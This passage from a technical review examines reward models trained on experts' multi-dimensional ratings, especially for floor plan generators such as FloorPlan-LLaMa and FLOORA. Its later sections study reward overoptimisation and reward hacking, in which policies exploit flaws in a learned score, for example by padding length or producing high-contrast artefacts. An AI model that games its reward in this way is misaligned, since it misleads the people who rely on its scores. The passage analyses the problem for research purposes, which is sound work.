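$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(s_k(x,y_k^{+}) - s_k(x,y_k^{-})\big)$$

The resulting scores are harder to combine. Each dimension has its own arbitrary zero, and its unit depends on how much the judges agree, because a one-point lead always means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. If architects agree closely about circulation but barely about appearance, circulation scores will spread widely and appearance scores will bunch together. A plain sum would then give circulation more influence, although nobody chose to give it more weight.

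A single overall preference needs only one Bradley–Terry term. Like an overall rating, it can reflect qualities that none of the rated dimensions cover, but it doesn't show why the expert preferred one plan to another.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, compared training on scores with training on preferences, using the same texts, but for overall writing quality rather than separate dimensions. Trained writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models, and each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained models on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on 4,729 human choices between texts from five datasets. Experts made the choices in four datasets and crowd workers in the fifth. A scorer built on the text encoder ModernBERT-Large picked the preferred text 67.7 per cent of the time after training on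 preferences, 73.4 per cent after training on scores and 74.3 per cent after training on both. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, training on both was again best, at 60.6 per cent, but preferences alone (57.6) did better than scores alone (47.9). The results support collecting both kinds of label but do not show which is better alone.

### Separate models or shared ones

With a separate model for each dimension, an error in the circulation model need not affect the daylight score. But running three models takes three times as much compute, and each must learn to interpret floor plans from the same 1,000 examples. Most multi-output reward models therefore share one network, which turns the prompt $x$ and output $y$ into a list of features $f(x,y)$. Each dimension $k$ adds only a set of weights $w_k$, so its score is $s_k(x,y) = w_k^{\top} f(x,y)$. But if the shared features don't capture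 a blocked door, none of the scores will reflect it.

ArmoRM, the model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built in 2024, is an early example for text. They took an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, froze its network and fitted a linear layer to ratings of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, the gating layer, then sets the weights of these qualities for each prompt. The final score is

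$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, s'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

where $s'_k$ is a quality's predicted score after a correction for verbosity, explained below. The researchers fitted the gating layer to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. It can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a maths problem, and a version for buildings could weight circulation more heavily for a hospital than for a holiday cabin. Since the weights depend only on the prompt, a policy cannot change them by altering its output.

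ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two text replies higher. The preference model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen network scored 83.6. RewardBench combines many datasets, so neither figure measures agreement with a particular group of experts.

Ratings on several dimensions are expensive, while simple preferences are plentiful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore trained one shared network on both. If $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the set of preferences and $\mathcal{D}_M$ the set of rated replies, their loss is

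$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(f(x,y^{+}) - f(x,y^{-}))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_M}\big\lVert W_M^{\top} f(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\big\rVert^2$$

The weights $w_S$ give an overall score, and the matrix $W_M$ gives one score per dimension. The two datasets don't have to contain the same replies, so an architecture firm could combine a few hundred plans rated on every dimension with thousands of quick comparisons.

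Zhang and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar prompts by training reward models on the Unified-Feedback collection and measuring their accuracy on two other sets of preferences. The joint model also learned from HelpSteer2, which contains about 20,000 replies that people rated on qualities such as correctness and coherence. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the preferred reply. The test preferences are general ones between chatbot replies, and the paper does not attribute them to specialists.

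| Preference pairs used | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Preferences only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Three preference models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | Joint training | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Preferences only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Three preference models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
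| 40,000 | Joint training | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Joint training helped substantially on HHH-Alignment but less on MT-Bench, where the three combined models did slightly better than the joint model with 400,000 pairs. The joint model had also seen 20,000 replies that the others had not, which might explain some of its lead. In a smaller experiment that partly addresses this concern, Zhang and colleagues used one dataset, UltraFeedback, for both ratings and preferences, and joint training still raised the preference output's RewardBench score from 52.9 to 56.4.

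Adding preference pairs improved the dimension scores too. With Mistral 7B as the shared network, a model fitted only to HelpSteer2's ratings scored 66.0 on RewardBench, and adding 40,000 preference pairs raised this to 79.9. This is encouraging for architecture, where full ratings will always be scarce.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against the joint model, with no KL penalty, and applied best-of-n sampling with up to 405 draws. Other models, rather than people, judged the results. Another reward model, with seven billion parameters, provided the reference score, which kept rising, including on unfamiliar prompts. GPT-4o compared policies trained on familiar prompts and preferred the joint model's policy to the preference-only model's in 75.7 per cent of cases.

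Their theoretical argument is that a high overall score guarantees a reasonable average across the dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, s_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

Here $s_S$ is the overall score, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The result assumes that preferred replies tend to have better dimension scores. It is weak if $\varepsilon$ is large, which can happen when the dimensions contain a lot of information unrelated to the overall preference. It also applies to predicted scores, not expert ratings. The average can be good even when one dimension is very bad.

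### Models that write a critique first

Some reward models write a critique explaining their judgement before they give a score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, notes that these critiques can rate one output or compare two, and can suggest improvements. An architect could read a critique and see that the model had mistaken a cupboard for a bathroom.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, built a model of this kind for generated and edited images. It writes a justification and gives a score from 1 to 4 on each of four dimensions: faithfulness to the request, faithfulness to the original image, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of text. Human explanations were too expensive to collect, so the researchers derived them from about 80,000 existing preference pairs, whose labels they do not describe as expert. If $x$ is a request with two images, $\ell$ the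 label showing which image people preferred and $z$ a critique, their method tries to raise a lower bound on the probability of the label:

$$\log P(\ell|x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\ell|x,z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x,\ell)\,\|\,P(z|x)\big)$$

The first term favours critiques that lead to the right verdict. The second penalises critiques that the finished model would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer.

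The researchers tell a larger "teacher" model which image people preferred, and it writes a critique supporting that choice. They then give the teacher the critique without the label and keep the critique only if the teacher picks the same image. About 72 per cent of critiques pass. The teacher then scores each image separately, using the critique as a hint. Finally, the smaller RationalRewards model learns to produce the critiques and verdicts by minimising $-\log P(z,\ell|x)$ over the pairs and the corresponding loss over the single images.

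On GenAI-Bench's image-editing pairs, RationalRewards matched the preference label 80.1 per cent of the time, up from 50.1 per cent before this training. A control that learned from the teacher without the method reached 62.8 per cent, so the method seems to add more than the teacher's knowledge. However, these tests don't show that the dimension scores are right, and the filter checks only that a critique implies the correct overall winner. The teacher's critique could credit an image's lighting when people had preferred its composition and still pass.

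Wang, Wei and colleagues also argue that a reward model is harder to exploit when it must justify every score. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev against RationalRewards raised its score on the UniGenBench++ benchmark from 60.97 to 70.34, while training against a score-only reward model lowered it to 60.12. The two reward models also differ in their training data and underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critiques. The researchers support the claim with benchmark scores, training curves and example images, not with an expert panel.

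Experts' written comments would allow a more direct check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to count how many points in a generated critique match points that people made. If a critique of a plan makes four points, and two of them match the five that the architects made, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/5. The critique's score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.44. Low recall would show that the model that wrote the critique had reached its verdict without identifying most of the points the architects made.

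### Combining the dimensions

Once the model predicts a score for each dimension, an aggregation rule must combine the scores into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, in which a strength in one dimension makes up for a weakness in another at a fixed rate. The minimum, $\min_k s_k$, allows no compensation, and the geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_K)^{1/K}$, allows partial compensation. The table applies the three rules to one design that scores 7 on every dimension and another that scores 10, 9 and 2.

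| Rule | Design scoring 7, 7, 7 | Design scoring 10, 9, 2 | Gain if its 2 becomes 3 | Gain if its 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean | 7 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | 7 | 5.6 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the 2 is for an escape route, most architects would reject the second design, so the mean is clearly the wrong rule. They might prefer that design to a uniformly decent one if the 2 is for the elegance of the entrance hall. The engineers can find out how architects weigh such flaws by asking them for overall ratings of both kinds of design.

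The minimum and the geometric mean depend on how the engineers set the scale. A minimum makes sense only if a 4 for circulation is as bad as a 4 for daylight, which Bradley–Terry scores do not guarantee. The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. A design scoring 5.2 on every dimension has a lower geometric mean than the 10, 9, 2 design. But if the engineers subtract one point from every score, so that the scale runs from 0 to 9, the uniform design wins by 4.20 to 4.16. Shifting the scale never changes the ranking under a weighted sum.

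Noise also distorts the minimum. Suppose each predicted score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. If a plan's true scores are 7 on all three dimensions, its minimum predicted score will average about 6.15, because the minimum takes the lowest of three equally good scores after errors are added. If the true scores are 7, 10 and 10, the minimum will average 6.98, although the true minimum is 7 for both plans.

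### Learning the weights from overall ratings

Engineers can also estimate the weights from the architects' own overall ratings. If $o_i$ is the overall rating of plan $i$ and $r_{ik}$ its rating on dimension $k$, they fit

$$o_i = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_{ik} + e_i$$

and use the fitted $w_k$ in the weighted sum. ArmoRM's gating layer does something similar with preferences, but allows the weights to vary with the prompt.

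This works poorly when the dimensions are correlated, as they are likely to be. Take two dimensions, each with variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, rated on $n$ plans, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance of the error $e_i$. The uncertainty in the sum of the two weights and in their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 + \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(1+\rho)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 - \hat w_2) = \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

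When the circulation and daylight ratings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is 19 times that of the estimated sum. The ratings therefore show how much the two qualities matter together, but give little information about how to divide the weight between them.

Suppose the architects give circulation and daylight a weight of 0.4 each, but the fit returns 0.7 for circulation and 0.1 for daylight. A plan scoring 9 on both still gets the correct contribution of 7.2, and the error stays hidden as long as the two scores rise and fall together. A plan with 9 for circulation and 3 for daylight should get 4.8 but gets 6.6. Under the fitted weights, losing six points of daylight to gain one point of circulation raises the reward.

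Noisy ratings and unrated qualities can also bias the weights. If architects' daylight ratings are noisier than their circulation ratings, the fit will shift weight towards circulation, even if both matter equally. If nobody rated storage but plans with good circulation usually have good storage, the weight on circulation will partly reflect the value of storage. More plans of the same kind would not remove either bias. It would help to have architects rate plans that break the usual pattern, such as bright plans with awkward corridors, and to ask them directly how much each dimension matters.

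Wang, Xiong and colleagues faced an extreme case of correlation, because most of ArmoRM's 19 qualities were highly correlated with verbosity. No set of non-negative weights could cancel this preference for long replies. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score,

$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction may also remove real quality if longer replies in that dataset are better because they contain more useful information. Nor does it guarantee that the correlation stays at zero for the replies of a trained policy.

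### How well the models predict experts

In *Deep learning-based aesthetic evaluation of detached housing designs using rendered images*, As and As (2026) report a strong result for a single quality, the visual appeal of houses. They used 1,438 computer renderings from competitions on the website Arcbazar. Architects who had won competitions there had rated each house, and the researchers fitted an image-recognition network to the average rating. On images outside its training set, the network's predictions were off by 0.76 points on average and explained 83 per cent of the variance in the ratings ($R^2 = 0.834$).

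The figure of 0.83 is surprisingly high, given the limit that a panel's reliability sets. If these architects agreed with one another about as much as Brown and Gifford's did, reaching it would require about eight raters per image. As and As report neither the number of raters per image nor their agreement. They also split the images at random, so houses by the same designer or from the same competition could appear in both the training and test sets.

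The ratings may have made the task easier. As and As list 20 of the 479 actual scores in one test set. Six are 9 or higher, and the other fourteen are 5.5 or lower. Predicting the group average for each of those 20 houses would give an $R^2$ of 0.91. If the full dataset has the same gap, the network's accuracy mainly shows that it can tell very attractive renderings from mediocre ones. As and As suggest using such models to generate designs with better aesthetics, which would require fine distinctions within the top group. They tested only visual appeal, so their results give no evidence about function or circulation.

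Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing benchmark shows how one accuracy figure can conceal large differences. Their best scorer's 74.3 per cent is the average of its results on five datasets:

| Dataset | Texts compared | Final judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | Experts | 99.8 |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI writing, or two AI texts | Experts | 80.6 |
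| LAMP-test | AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitations | Experts | 67.3 |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts | Crowd workers | 51.0 |

A commercial detector of AI-written text, which does not measure quality, scored 100 per cent on Synthetic Mirror and 47.3 per cent on Style Mimic. Without Synthetic Mirror, the scorer's average falls to 67.9 per cent. Good results on a general benchmark do not carry over to expert judgement. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored 93 per cent on RewardBench but only 60.5 per cent here.

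### Why accuracy on existing work is not enough

A policy trained to raise the score will mostly produce outputs that the scorer already rates highly, so the scorer has to compare outputs of similar quality instead of separating good work from bad. In a further test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, nine professional writers ranked different versions of the same text. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 80 per cent of the time when the two scores differed by more than three points, but 55 per cent of the time when they differed by half a point or less.

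Training can also push outputs beyond the range of quality in the scorer's training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their scorer, trained on edited AI drafts, had not fully learned to reward better human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each assigned 7.5. The retrained scorer gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, but no expert had rated the added paragraphs individually. A reward model for floor plans would have a similar problem if the architects had rated only mediocre plans.

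Rare flaws that the scorer overrates are a greater danger because, as with plan C in the three-plan example, they barely affect accuracy until training makes them common. Training can also weaken the correlations between dimensions, because a policy can get a high reward without keeping daylight and circulation as closely linked as architects do.

The nine writers' rankings provide some evidence of how experts judge outputs selected for a high reward-model score. For each of 100 AI drafts, Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 edited versions and selected the one that scored highest. The writers gave these selections an average rank of 1.58 out of 3, with 1 the best, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the original draft. Their preferences matched the reward model's scores in 66 per cent of all comparisons. Selection by the reward model therefore improved quality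 as the writers judged it, but choosing from 20 versions is mild optimisation pressure, at most about 2.05 nats, and no policy had been trained against the reward model.

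## Training a floor plan generator on architects' ratings

In *FloorPlan-LLaMa*, Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to train a floor plan generator, rather than only to select high-scoring outputs. They fitted the reward model to architects' scores for functionality, flow (their word for circulation) and overall quality. Other architects then judged the trained generator's plans, so the study gives partial evidence on whether expert judgement follows a reward built from several rated dimensions.

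### The ratings

The dataset, ArchiMetricsNet, contains 24,000 rated plans. Of these, 14,000 came from RPLAN and 2,000 from each of four earlier generators (House-GAN, House-GAN++, HouseDiffusion and Tell2Design). The remaining 2,000 came from FloorPlan-LLaMa before it was trained on ratings. Including FloorPlan-LLaMa's own plans is sensible, because the reward model would later have to score plans like them, but they make up only a twelfth of the total.

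Experts scored each plan from 1 to 10 for functionality, flow and overall quality. Functionality covers the number of rooms, their uses and how they relate to one another. Flow covers efficient movement without needless crossings, and also privacy, such as a main bedroom set away from the public rooms. The overall score combines these two qualities with the annotator's own preferences, so it is not an independent check on the other two scores. It also takes into account innovation and the balance between aesthetics and practicality.

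The researchers trained 32 experts in architectural design and kept the 29 who met a consistency standard. Twenty-five of them rated plans, about 4,800 each on average. Five experts rated each plan independently, and the dataset records the average of their ratings. The other four experts checked quality by reviewing 30 per cent of the annotations, and annotators redid those with large discrepancies.

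These steps catch careless ratings, but they may also remove real differences in taste. Yin and colleagues report no coefficient of agreement, so the reliability of the averages is unknown.

Augmentation then expanded the 24,000 plans to 120,000 pairs of ratings, with plans drawn in several graphic styles. The paper calls these 120,000 "professionally evaluated samples", but the expansion added no expert judgement.

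The researchers sorted the plans into 165 categories by the number of rooms of each type, and 63 per cent of the categories scored below 5 overall. A generator that closely imitates such data will also reproduce its poor layouts, which is a good reason to train it on ratings too.

### One reward model for three dimensions

The reward model, FloorPlan-MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), takes an image of a plan $x$, a text description $d$ and the name of a dimension $c$. It converts all three into features with CLIP, a pair of networks that earlier training had taught to match images with text. Next it estimates how relevant each part of the description is to the named dimension, and ignores anything below a threshold of 0.3. For flow, it might keep words about access and drop words about floor area. It then combines the image with the remaining words into a list of features $f(x,d,c)$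 and multiplies this by the features of the description:

$$S(x,d\,|\,c) = \lambda\, f(x,d,c)\cdot f(d)$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned scale. Changing $c$ from "functionality" to "flow" gives a different score for the same plan from the same network.

Although the experts gave absolute ratings, the researchers trained the model on comparisons. For each pair of plans and each dimension, the label is 1 for the plan with the higher rating and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the model's scores for the two plans into predicted probabilities of winning, and training minimises the KL divergence between the labels and these probabilities, summed over the dimensions. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss when one plan has the higher rating, and it pushes the two scores together when the ratings tie.

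The conversion discards the size of each difference, which matters here because many differences are small. An average of five whole-number ratings moves in steps of 0.2, so one extra point from one expert turns a tie into a win. If the experts disagreed about as much as the panels in earlier studies of design, many of the narrow wins are noise.

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues compare three versions of the reward model. Without the step that relates the image to the text, the scores are 6.05 for functionality, 6.12 for flow and 6.08 overall. Adding that step raises them to 6.43, 6.18 and 6.32, and also filtering words by dimension raises them to 6.72, 6.37 and 6.59. Yin and colleagues read the increases as evidence that both components help, but a reward model that gives higher scores is not necessarily more accurate. The paper does not report how often each version agrees with architects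 on plans outside its training data, which would be a more useful measure.

### Training the generator

FloorPlan-LLaMa produces a plan much as a language model produces text. A separate network compresses a plan image into a grid of codes, each from a codebook of 16,384. The generator predicts the codes one at a time, starting from one of the 165 categories, and a decoder turns the grid into an image. For a second task, generating plans from written requests, the researchers used a version built on the language model Llama 3.2.

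For each description, the generator draws several plans and FloorPlan-MPS scores them. A function converts the scores into losses, and PPO uses their sum to make the generator more likely to produce high-scoring plans. The paper reports neither a KL penalty nor the final KL divergence, so it is unknown how strongly the generator was optimised.

It also gives no rule for combining the three dimensions. In the published algorithm, the reward depends on the plan and the description, but no dimension is named. PPO may have optimized the overall score alone, an average of the three scores, or something else.

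The table gives the results before and after this training. The three quality scores come from FloorPlan-MPS, the same model whose scores the generator was trained to raise. For FID, lower is better.

| Measure | From a category: before | After | From text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 6.27 | 7.18 | 7.08 | 7.30 |
| Flow | 5.91 | 6.53 | 7.02 | 7.15 |
| Overall | 6.31 | 6.62 | 7.08 | 7.25 |
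| FID | 15.92 | 16.72 | 15.43 | 16.73 |

All six quality scores rose, but this only confirms that PPO worked, and the scores would also rise if the policy were overoptimised. The size of the gains is also hard to interpret, because scores from a model trained only on comparisons have no natural zero or unit. Yin and colleagues do not explain why these scores appear to be on the experts' ten-point scale. The 0.91 rise in functionality may therefore not correspond to a 0.91-point rise in an architect's rating.

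The slightly worse FID means that the plans moved away from the reference set. That could be an improvement, given how many poor layouts the data contains, or the output could have become narrower or stranger. Two measures of similarity to a reference image also fell. SSIM went from 0.907 to 0.892, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel comparison, went from 62.23 to 60.03. These figures need caution because when the researchers compressed real plans and decoded them again, SSIM was only 0.786 and PSNR 24.72. New plans that pass through the same decoder should not match a reference better than that, so the researchers probably calculated the two sets of figures differently.

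### The architects' check

In a separate test, eight doctoral students in architecture and five professional architects scored 150 sets of images from different generators for "architectural layout rationality" from 1 to 10. None of these judges had annotated the dataset. The trained FloorPlan-LLaMa had the highest mean score of all the generators, including its untrained version, and the judges preferred its plans most often.

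The study's most important result is that the reward model's scores changed in the same direction as the judgements of thirteen experts who had no part in building it. The experts checked only plans generated from a category, so the smaller gains on written requests are supported only by the reward model's scores. The paper does not mention whether the experts knew which generator had drawn each plan.

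The standard deviation of the judges' scores also fell, from 2.20 before training to 1.90 after. Yin and colleagues interpret this as more consistent evaluation. But the standard deviation also depends on how much the plans differ, so it could have fallen because the generator produced fewer very bad plans or lost variety. Breaking the ratings down by judge and by plan, and measuring how varied the plans are, could separate these explanations.

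An improvement over the untrained generator also doesn't rule out overoptimisation. In the earlier example with three plans, a panel that saw only the untrained policy and the policy at β = 1 would report an improvement, although quality had already passed its peak. Yin and colleagues compared one untrained generator with one trained generator, so their data cannot show whether architects would have preferred a version from partway through training.

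The check also cannot show which dimension improved, because the judges gave one score for rationality and did not score functionality and flow separately. That score could still have gone up if training had improved the rooms but made the circulation slightly worse.

In the appendices, three architects with doctorates comment on about 180 example plans. They mostly note rooms more than twice as long as they are wide, L-shaped rooms, and bathrooms with no direct access from the living room. A program could detect most of these faults, which is a reason to combine learned scores with rule-based rewards.

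The architects objected to a "dark room" in seven plans, usually a bathroom but once also a bedroom. The definitions of functionality and flow do not include daylight, and neither does the researchers' list of six typical layout faults. An annotator could have lowered a plan's overall score for a dark room, but the instructions did not ensure this. This is a real case of the omission described in the earlier example of the dark bedrooms, although the comments do not show whether training made such rooms more common.

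*PlanCraft* (2026), a paper on a later generator of furnished homes, includes FloorPlan-LLaMa in a figure of example outputs with their faults marked in red. The examples show that faulty plans still occur, but not how often, because they were chosen for a paper on a rival generator.

### Why the overall score rose least

When the generator started from a category, functionality rose by 0.91 and flow by 0.62, but the overall score rose by only 0.31. Training may have improved functionality and flow at the expense of everything else. If the overall score were the plain average of functionality and flow plus a remainder for other qualities, that remainder would have fallen from +0.22 to −0.24.

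The pattern didn't recur on written requests. The overall score rose by 0.17, between the gains in functionality (0.22) and flow (0.13), and the same remainder stayed at about 0.03. But those gains were small, perhaps too small for a side effect to show.

The shortfall could have other explanations. Experts may weigh functionality and flow unequally or penalise the weaker of the two, so the plain average may be the wrong comparison. A point of overall quality also need not equal a point of functionality on the reward model's scale. That difference alone would not easily explain why the shortfall appeared in only one of the two tasks, but the descriptions given to the reward model also differ between the tasks. And if PPO optimised functionality and flow directly, the overall score would have risen only as a by-product.

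The overall score does seem to reflect something beyond functionality and flow. FloorPlanDiffusion, another generator in the comparison, scored 6.14 for functionality and 6.06 for flow but only 5.23 overall. The breakdown of the human scores covers five models but not FloorPlanDiffusion, so we can't tell from it whether architects also dislike its plans more than their functionality and flow would suggest.

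### Other generators trained on preferences

Many recent systems for floor plans and interiors use reinforcement learning or preference training, but few learn from designers' judgements. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) averages two computed rewards, one for the requested room connections and one for total area. *DreamHome-Pano* (2026), which generates panoramic images of interiors, includes HPSv3, a learned score for general human aesthetics. An earlier version of HPSv3 did little better than chance at predicting which image professional designers preferred.

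*OptiScene* (2025) arranges furniture and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. The first stage uses 2,200 layouts selected as reasonable and functional. In the second stage, the rejected layouts are good ones that the researchers spoiled by pushing furniture through a wall or into another piece. Such pairs teach a model to avoid obvious errors, but not which of two sound layouts a designer would choose. *PreferenceScene* (2026) uses feedback to personalise indoor scenes rather than to learn a profession's shared standard.

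*RenoLayout* comes closer, because in the first stage of its DPO training the preferred plan is always a professional designer's. The rejected plan comes from the model, fails a physical check and carries out fewer of the requested changes. Later stages rely on rules. Across DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed, the share of plans passing all 22 checks rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and scores from four model judges rose by 0.44 to 0.77 points out of 10.

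Three interior designers then rated the final model's plans for all 200 test cases without knowing where the plans came from. The model's plans averaged 5.43 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for plans by human designers. The three did not rate plans from the model before this training, so their ratings don't show whether training narrowed the gap.

FLOORA, the apartment-building generator from Autodesk Research, has the most architectural feedback. Architects' rankings of its layouts gave about 90,000 preference pairs, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them. It predicts one overall preference and has no separate dimensions. They then trained the generator on

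$$R = \lambda_{\text{RM}} \tanh\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{RM}}}{\alpha}\right) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and the $R_i$ are rule-based terms for things like overlapping rooms and the number of corridors. The $\tanh$ function keeps the learned part between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 3$, the value the researchers chose, a score of 3 contributes 0.76, a score of 6 contributes 0.96 and a score of 9 contributes 0.995, so the policy gains almost nothing by pushing an already high score higher. Without this limit, the learned score dominated the rules.

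The researchers tested what the architects' preferences added by comparing generators trained on both the rules and the learned reward with generators trained on the rules alone. The judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model that had matched architects' preferences on 77.5 per cent of 10,000 pairs. It preferred the rules-only version at 410 million parameters, but increasingly favoured the learned reward as the generators grew, most strongly at 1.7 billion. The smaller generator also had a smaller reward model, so the result does not show which of the two made the learned reward less effective at that size. The judge also disagreed with architects on more than a fifth of ordinary pairs, and it may be less accurate when both plans come from similar, well-trained generators.

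In a different comparison, ten human labellers (the researchers also use this term for the architects who gave feedback) judged FLOORA against large general-purpose models on 100 buildings and chose FLOORA as best in 89.3 per cent of evaluations. This shows that the whole training method works well, but the method includes specialised pre-training, layouts corrected by architects and rule-based rewards as well as training on architects' ratings.

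FLOORA's method of collecting feedback could provide better evidence. Architects rated layouts on a five-point scale over several rounds, and the researchers updated the generator between rounds. If the buildings and the architects stayed comparable, the mean rating in each round would show whether experts found the later generators better. The main results do not include these mean ratings. They show that performance improved as feedback accumulated, with smaller gains later, but the researchers point out that the amount of data and the quality of the generator producing it changed together.

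In *Combining Generative Adversarial Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Floor Plan Layout Generation*, Güldilek, Ilal and Ekici (2025) did not use a reward model. Users rated each new plan from 1 to 10, and PPO used those ratings directly to steer House-GAN++. The policy therefore cannot exploit a reward model's mistakes, but it can still learn to produce faults that the user overlooks. The researchers describe the tenth plan as more balanced and closer to the user's wishes than the first, but no independent panel judged the plans. They also warn that constant rating is slow and tires users, which is the problem reward models are meant to solve.

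A search of work from 2025 and 2026 on floor plans, buildings and interiors found no clear case of independent experts rating a generator's output at several points during training. The amount of rating work may not be the main obstacle. Thirteen judges each rating 150 plans from each of ten stages of training would produce 19,500 ratings, about a sixth of the 120,000 individual expert assessments behind ArchiMetricsNet.

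## What happens to a single learned preference score under optimisation

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues ran an experiment with text summaries that has not been done with floor plans. They trained a series of summarising policies at increasing optimisation pressure and asked people to judge the output of each one. The reward was a single learned score for overall preference.

### Human judgements of summaries

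The policies differed in the size of the KL penalty. The lay labellers compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' judgements fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. One policy had moved 250 nats from the starting policy. Over a summary of at most 48 tokens, that is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was roughly 180 times more likely than under the starting policy.

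The same pool of labellers provided the training comparisons and the final judgements. The decline therefore occurred mainly because the reward model predicted those labellers' preferences incorrectly.

The reward model was less reliable at recognising improvements that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model gave the edited version a higher score. Their larger model did so 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent of the time that a separate group of people chose the edited version. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the model favoured it only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the larger policy's advantage over ordinary supervised training.

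In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies amplify features like length because these are easier to produce than real improvements. Their example for images is high-contrast artefacts. A scorer trained on the visual appeal of house renderings could have the same weakness and reward dramatic lighting over a better house. The evidence from image generators in *RationalRewards* is slight and involves no human judges.

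Overoptimisation does not justify going back to a fixed formula, which can do worse than a learned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Human-judged quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs from the supervised policies but only about 50 per cent of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback, which is no better than guessing. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers on 62 per cent of pairs from that policy.

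Labellers rated the policies in the main results from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. These policies beat the supervised policies on all four, most clearly on coverage. Training on one overall preference can therefore improve several dimensions at once if it stops in time.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the large one for the reference score.

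They write the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. On a scale where the starting policy averages zero, the reference score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty in the training objective. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it diminish sooner. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

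Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

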